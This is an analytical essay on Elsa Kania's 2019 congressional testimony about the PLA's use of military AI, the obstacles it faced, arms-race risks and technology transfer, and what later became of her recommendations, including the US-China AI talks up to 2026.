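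In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that the policy debate in Washington often treated China's goals for fusion as if it had already achieved them. She had told Borgeas something similar, but the warning in her testimony was weaker, and its long lists of plans and partnerships could easily leave the opposite impression. The contract studies suggest a middle position, in which private companies do sell AI to the PLA but not every Chinese technology company is part of the military.

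### The ten obstacles

Kania devotes several pages to ten obstacles, and later analysts have taken most of them seriously. In the 2023 study *Overtaking on the Curve*, Lee wrote that most Chinese and many foreign analysts seemed to think the PLA was still far from any revolutionary use of AI, and he described the PLA as still struggling with institutional reform.

**Organization and Party control.** The PLA is highly centralized, and Kania notes that trust tends to be low in authoritarian militaries. This matters for AI because junior people are often the first to see it fail. A lieutenant who notices that a drone keeps mistaking tractors for tanks must feel safe reporting it, or the software won't improve. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick similarly thought that centralized decision-making might keep the PLA from making good use of software that advises commanders.

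Political work takes time away from training, and Kania doubted that indoctrination encouraged creativity. Some Chinese authors even wanted AI to have the right political qualities and avoid disloyalty. She also worried about the PLA's slow progress on doctrine. The PLA started preparing a set of operational regulations in 2004 and began to issue them in 2020.

Kania expected the 2015 reforms to be disruptive. On April 19, 2024, China dissolved the Strategic Support Force, one of the main organizations created by those reforms, and divided its work among an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force. People applying AI to space, cyber and electronic warfare thus went through their second major reorganization in less than nine years. The dissolution doesn't prove that the Strategic Support Force had failed. The Information Support Force, which is responsible for the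 PLA's networks, might make it easier for units to share data.

Kania is also concerned about corruption. In June 2024 the Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defense minister, for bribery. From 2017 to 2022 he had run the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department, which oversees weapons buying and which Kania describes as a funder of research on AI and unmanned systems. By January 2026 most of the Commission's members had been removed, which made the disruption worse, though nobody has shown how much it delayed particular AI programs.

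By spring 2019, the PLA reportedly had recruitment stations at more than 2,500 colleges and universities. It was also offering civilian jobs to people with advanced degrees in computer science and AI. But technology companies wanted the same people, and there weren't enough of them. Bresnick later wrote that it was still unclear whether the PLA had the skilled workforce it needed.

The PLA's training had become less scripted and more realistic, and Kania thought that virtual reality and AI war games could improve it further. She was less sure that exercises could make up for the lack of combat experience. American officers had also once been very enthusiastic about the revolution in military affairs, until they found in real wars that some of the promised technology didn't work as expected. The PLA hasn't had its expectations corrected in this way. The evidence on this question has changed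 less since 2019 than the evidence on organization, because only a war would fully test whether exercises are enough.

Kania doubted that China's huge population gave it a military advantage in data, although Americans often assumed it did. Shopping records won't teach a computer to recognize a submarine by its sound. Satellite imagery is an exception, since civilian and military users often want software to find the same kinds of objects. A navy that has good submarine recordings may also keep them on a system that other services can't use. Chinese researchers complained about weak data analysis, security and the supply of training data. The PLA also had to clean and label its data, although cheap commercial labeling services could help with the less secret material.

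Later research supports her on this point. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) examined Chinese defense experts' doubts about whether their military was ready, including prominent concerns about data, networks and testing. These doubts are useful evidence because the experts had little reason to make the PLA look weak to foreigners, though some may have wanted more money for their own fields.

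The PLA's plan to modernize in overlapping stages adds to the difficulty. CSET notes that Xi's goals for 2020 were basic mechanization and progress in informatization. Stokes (2024) wrote in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* that Beijing sees moving through these stages as necessary to keep pace with changes in warfare. Some units were therefore preparing for AI while still acquiring the networks that would supply it with data.

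Kania said China's industrial policies had a mixed record, with apparent success in 5G mobile networks but slow progress in semiconductors. She worried that poor coordination or corruption would undermine military-civil fusion, and that so much public money could distort the market and create an "AI bubble". China was better at applying AI than at basic research, and it had developed relatively few of its own tools and algorithms.

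Of these weaknesses, chips have attracted the most attention. Bresnick wrote that Beijing still depended on foreign semiconductors for its most advanced AI and that American export controls had slowed it somewhat. *Harnessed Lightning* found that some Chinese suppliers made a business of buying foreign data or components and reselling them to PLA units or sanctioned defense companies. This is evidence that the PLA wanted foreign technology and that restrictions on named organizations could be evaded.

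A shortage of advanced chips affects some military programs more than others. Training a very large model takes enormous computing power, while a drone that only has to recognize a few kinds of vehicle can run a small program on a modest chip. Kania's list of Chinese research includes machine learning for use where computing power is limited. Export controls could therefore hold back the PLA's most advanced planning software but do little to stop it from fielding cheap drones that find their own targets.

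## Strategic risks and the recommendations to Congress

Drones could also help start a crisis. Kania warns of confrontations over drones in disputed territory, and of accidents as people struggle to operate more complicated machines. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship had seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea, then returned it five days later. Navies may be tempted to seize uncrewed vessels because doing so is less risky than seizing crewed ones, but such seizures are also easier to forgive. Thirteen days after Kania testified, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said, killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

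### How a race could start

Kania's larger worry is about peacetime. Her argument starts with the difficulty of observing military AI, which mostly improves weapons that already exist. Analysts can count new missile silos in satellite photographs, but a destroyer looks the same after an update that improves its submarine-tracking software. As a result, neither military can tell how much stronger the other has become.

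Kania told the commissioners that she had seen Chinese assessments that overestimated the US military and, occasionally, American ones that overestimated the PLA. Planners who can't measure a threat tend to assume the worst. If each side builds to match an exaggerated rival, both spend more without becoming safer, which international relations scholars call a security dilemma.

Displays that militaries stage to deter rivals can instead alarm them. If one side publicly flies a drone swarm, for example, the other side's planners may treat it as proof that they were right to worry. A military that thinks it is behind may then put AI into service before testing it properly. In Kania's worst case, speed would "take precedence over safety and surety". Surety is a nuclear weapons term meaning that a weapon works when ordered to and never otherwise.

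The first part of this argument is stronger than the last. Software is hard to observe, and Chinese strategists' alarm at the Third Offset Strategy is a fair example of assuming the worst. But Kania gives no example here of a military that skipped safety tests because of a rival. Generals also have a selfish reason to want reliable weapons, since a faulty drone could attack their own side. Still, many faults show up only in war, while officers get credit for a new system right away. Kania found it encouraging that specialists in both countries were aware of the danger.

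Kania also told the commissioners to follow the PLA's work on underwater robots and anti-submarine warfare, which could weaken strategic stability. China and the United States both put nuclear missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find. A government that believed, even wrongly, that enemy drones could follow its submarines would be under pressure to use its missiles early in a crisis, before it lost them.

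Kania thought American troops would probably encounter Chinese AI before any war with the PLA. China's defense companies were exporting drones and partly autonomous weapons, which armed groups might use against US forces. She called this "a much more likely scenario".

### The phrase "AI arms race"

Even so, Kania objects to the phrase "AI arms race" because it can mislead. She writes that AI is a general-purpose technology with many uses. At the same hearing, Toner explained that people usually call a technology "dual-use" when it has military uses and some civilian ones, as rocketry does. Military uses are only a small part of the total for a general-purpose technology such as electricity. People don't describe the spread of electricity as an arms race, although modern weapons depend on it.

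Kania's warning and her objection are compatible if the race is to build particular weapons. Two militaries can compete to build drone swarms while hospitals in Shanghai and Boston improve the same image-recognition software without threatening anyone. The wording matters because a government that sees all AI as a weapon will be inclined to restrict all of it, including the hospitals' software.

A harder problem is that Kania's main advice, that the United States compete more vigorously, could spur the PLA to do the same. The Third Offset Strategy had already had that effect, and a bigger American budget for military AI could have it again. She also recommends preparing to mobilize industry for a large-scale war. The PLA could reasonably find that alarming, just as Americans were alarmed by similar Chinese planning under military-civil fusion.

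Kania partly answers this objection. She suggests that Congress consider supporting talks between American and Chinese officials or officers on AI safety and security, and hopes that the two militaries could discuss how to reduce risks and manage crises. Much of the spending she recommends is for schools, scholarships and basic research, which threaten the PLA far less directly than a new missile would. She also writes that both countries may fail to achieve a lasting advantage, which weakens the case for rushing.

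But the talks are only one of her seventeen main recommendations, and she doesn't explain how they would deal with software being hard to inspect. The talks might do better to focus on behavior, since two navies can agree how close a drone may come to a warship without knowing anything about each other's code.

### What she asked Congress to do

Kania's recommendations fall into three groups, the first of which covers science and education. She wants more money for basic research, perhaps at levels comparable to the Cold War, along with scholarships in priority subjects and a national strategy for AI in education. She also wants talented foreign students and researchers to be able to stay, possibly with a faster route to citizenship. Finally, she recommends more joint research with allies and better protection for sensitive information such as facial and genetic data.

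Her second group of recommendations is about the military. Commissioner Borgeas asked whether defense companies' need for a financial return was slowing American progress. Kania answered that the US defense budget seemed to favor maintaining existing equipment over innovation, and her written statement asks Congress to invest more in future capabilities. She wants the armed forces to find and reward people with technical skills, and praises an Air Force program that treats computer languages rather like foreign languages. She also asks Congress to fund the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center "at the levels deemed necessary". The Pentagon had created the center in 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces.

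Kania's recommendations are weak on budgeting. She rarely says how much money she wants or what Congress should cut to pay for it, so a member of Congress could agree with nearly all of them and still not know what to put in a budget.

In her last group of recommendations, Kania called for "carefully calibrated" measures against the transfer of technology to China.

### Incubators, talent plans and visiting scientists

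The methods Kania describes range from stealing blueprints, which is illegal, to buying companies and forming research partnerships, which are usually legal. She thinks theft may matter less in AI than in other fields because so much of the research is already public. Skilled people are harder to recruit, and China didn't have enough of them.

Chinese officials speak of companies "going out" to invest and do research abroad, and of "bringing in" technology and talent. Zhongguancun, Beijing's high-tech district, did both. Its investment arm opened an innovation center in Silicon Valley in May 2016 and another in Boston in April 2018, with Beijing officials at the launch. A center in Heidelberg, Germany, followed a month later. A Shenzhen program planned others in cities including Seattle, London, Tel Aviv and Toronto.

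These centers help start-ups grow and find Chinese partners. This is normally legal, and founders short of money may welcome it. Kania's list shows how widely the centers had spread, but she doesn't identify any technology that reached the PLA through one of them.

China also ran talent plans, which offered scientists abroad incentives to work in China. Many of these plans were aimed at people of Chinese descent, but Kania notes that numerous scientists with no family connection to China also took part.

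The evidence of a military link is stronger for visiting scientists. Kania cited an estimate by Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that the PLA had sent several thousand scientists to study or work abroad. Some hid their military affiliation. The National University of Defense Technology was especially active in these exchanges, and several of the Academy of Military Science's AI researchers had studied or worked at foreign universities. Kania also asked whether American universities should reconsider long-standing partnerships with Tsinghua.

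Kania recommends that the government identify recruitment organizations with links to the Chinese state, hire more counterintelligence officers who know the language and the technology, and review research partnerships that receive foreign state money. Independent scientists would advise on disputed cases. She also wants the United States to share information with its allies, because a company that can't buy a chipmaker in California may try to buy one in Denmark.

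Along with these measures, Kania asks for due process for the accused and an independent study of cases in which the government charged innocent people. Her note cites the case of Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University. In 2015 prosecutors accused him of sending China the design of a device called a pocket heater, then dropped the charges after experts explained that the drawings showed something else. An advisory board of scientists might have caught the mistake before his arrest.

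### Toner and Ding

Toner was more worried that restrictions would hurt the United States. She told the commissioners that AI differed from rocket fuel, where a visiting researcher could take a formula home and use it at once, because AI researchers published most of their advances online anyway. The United States also gained from openness. Researchers around the world, including in China, built their systems with free software from Google and Facebook, and this gave the companies influence that others could not steal.

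Toner considered people the main American advantage. In 2015, 59 percent of computer scientists with doctorates working in the United States were born abroad. More than 85 percent of Chinese doctoral students in computer science and engineering said they intended to stay, and nearly that many stayed. She called American immigration limits "a self-inflicted wound" and wrote that keeping out top Chinese researchers would be "a dream come true for the Chinese government".

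When Borgeas asked about applicants with state sponsorship, she said the government should refuse some who had strong ties to institutions of concern, though she thought they were a very small minority. That exception is important because her argument about published research doesn't fully answer Kania's concern. If skilled people matter most in AI, training a PLA scientist helps the PLA even if every paper from the laboratory is free to read.

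Toner borrowed a test from Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, for deciding which technologies to control. Controls make more sense when a technology is essential to weapons, when few people outside the United States and like-minded countries understand it, and when those countries are ahead. A secret method for guiding a missile might meet the test, but most AI research would not, because it has many civilian uses and people all over the world know how to do it.

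Toner and Kania disagreed about Xinjiang, where China has carried out mass surveillance and detention of Uyghurs. Toner thought people overstated AI's role there, because the authorities relied heavily on checkpoints, phone searches and other simple methods. Kania considered surveillance technology central to the repression, partly because people feared it even where the systems were incomplete. Toner still said Congress should consider barring American investment in the companies involved.

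Ding tried to measure where China and the United States stood in AI. Chinese inventors filed more AI patents, but applicants later sought protection abroad for only 4 percent of the patents first filed in China, compared with 32 percent of those first filed in the United States. According to a Chinese government white paper, the main developers of 66 percent of the world's open-source AI software were based in the United States, compared with 13 percent in China. By one count, which defined experts narrowly, 41 percent were in the United States and 2 percent in China. In the military patents he cited, the United States led China by about seven to one from 2003 to 2015.

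He also found Chinese strengths, particularly in facial recognition and Chinese-language processing, but he wrote in his testimony that the United States has "a decisive advantage in many business applications". In its short summary of the hearing, CSET reports nearly the opposite, crediting him with highlighting China's "comparative success in adopting business applications of AI".

Ding thought the United States was ahead, so he called keeping existing policy "a defensible policy option". He feared a hasty response like the one to Sputnik, though he acknowledged that Sputnik had also led to the agency that became DARPA. He wanted Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised lawmakers from 1972 to 1995, and to give more attention to AI accidents. He also wanted the Pentagon to lend to risky start-ups. Neurala, a drone company, had failed to attract investment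 from the US military and turned to a firm backed by a Chinese state-run company. A loan might have kept that investor out without a new restriction.

Commissioner James Talent asked whether Kania and Ding were contradicting each other. Both said no, and Toner explained that Ding studied current capabilities while Kania studied China's intentions and hopes. Toner's explanation is mostly right, but Kania and Ding still gave Congress different advice about urgency. Kania thought China might have a major advantage in talent in 10 or 20 years, which is about how long schools and universities take to produce experts.

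Commissioner Lee asked how Americans would know when it was becoming too late. Kania answered that they should watch talent. Toner doubted that such a moment would come, because she saw AI as the next wave of improvements in software. She thought the Pentagon's most important AI problem was how it bought software and managed its data, which is very close to one of the obstacles Kania had found in the PLA.

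### What happened to the recommendations

Kania suggested reviving the National Security Higher Education Advisory Board, where university presidents met with the FBI until the FBI disbanded it in 2018. In its November 2019 report, the Commission asked Congress to require an FBI board of university and government representatives that would protect research from espionage, according to the Alliance for American Manufacturing, a group formed by manufacturers and the steelworkers' union. The news outlet NTD called this a "re-establishment". Kania may have influenced the Commission, but the American Council on Education had already asked the FBI to revive the board in an April 2018 letter, which she cites.

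In December 2019, Congress instead created a working group of federal agencies on research security and told the National Academies to set up a forum where scientists, companies and security officials could meet. These bodies did part of the old board's job, and there is little public evidence that the board itself returned.

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center lasted until 2022, when the Pentagon merged it into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The new office also took over work on data and software, which was closer to Toner's priorities. In 2025 the Pentagon placed it under the official in charge of research and engineering.

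The government was slower to act on due process. The Justice Department had started its China Initiative, a program against economic espionage and technology theft, seven months before Kania testified. Prosecutors later charged several academics over undisclosed ties to China, and some of the cases failed. Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was arrested in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped the charges a year later. Kania had asked for an independent assessment, but the department reviewed the initiative itself. It ended the program after that review, in February 2022, saying that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias.

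Congress authorized more research funding than it provided. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, but the agency received about $9.1 billion. The Trump administration proposed cutting the agency's 2026 budget by more than half, and Congress rejected most of the cut.

Policy on student visas departed furthest from her advice. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organizations that supported military-civil fusion, and within months the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. President Biden kept the ban. It did not cover all Chinese students, but military-civil fusion is such a broad idea that officials could apply the ban widely. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical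 fields. Within weeks, Trump said that Chinese students were welcome. The number of Chinese students in the United States fell from about 370,000 in 2019–20 to about 277,000 in 2023–24, though the pandemic was also a cause.

### Talks with China

The two militaries discussed AI, at least briefly. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, said in testimony published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that he gave a presentation during defense talks with the PLA in 2021. It covered ways to reduce the risk of unintended clashes and escalation from military AI, which is very close to what Kania had proposed.

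In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement addressed the most dangerous use of AI, but it was a political statement with no means of verification, and it didn't cover drones or conventional missiles.

The two governments agreed to a broader arrangement in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported for Axios that a new dialogue would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one says "AI" instead of "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage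 mentions the armed forces or defines an incident, so it isn't clear whether a drone collision at sea would count.

*‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the meeting, Xi told Trump the two countries could continue their dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called that month's discussions the countries' first AI dialogue, but American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI.
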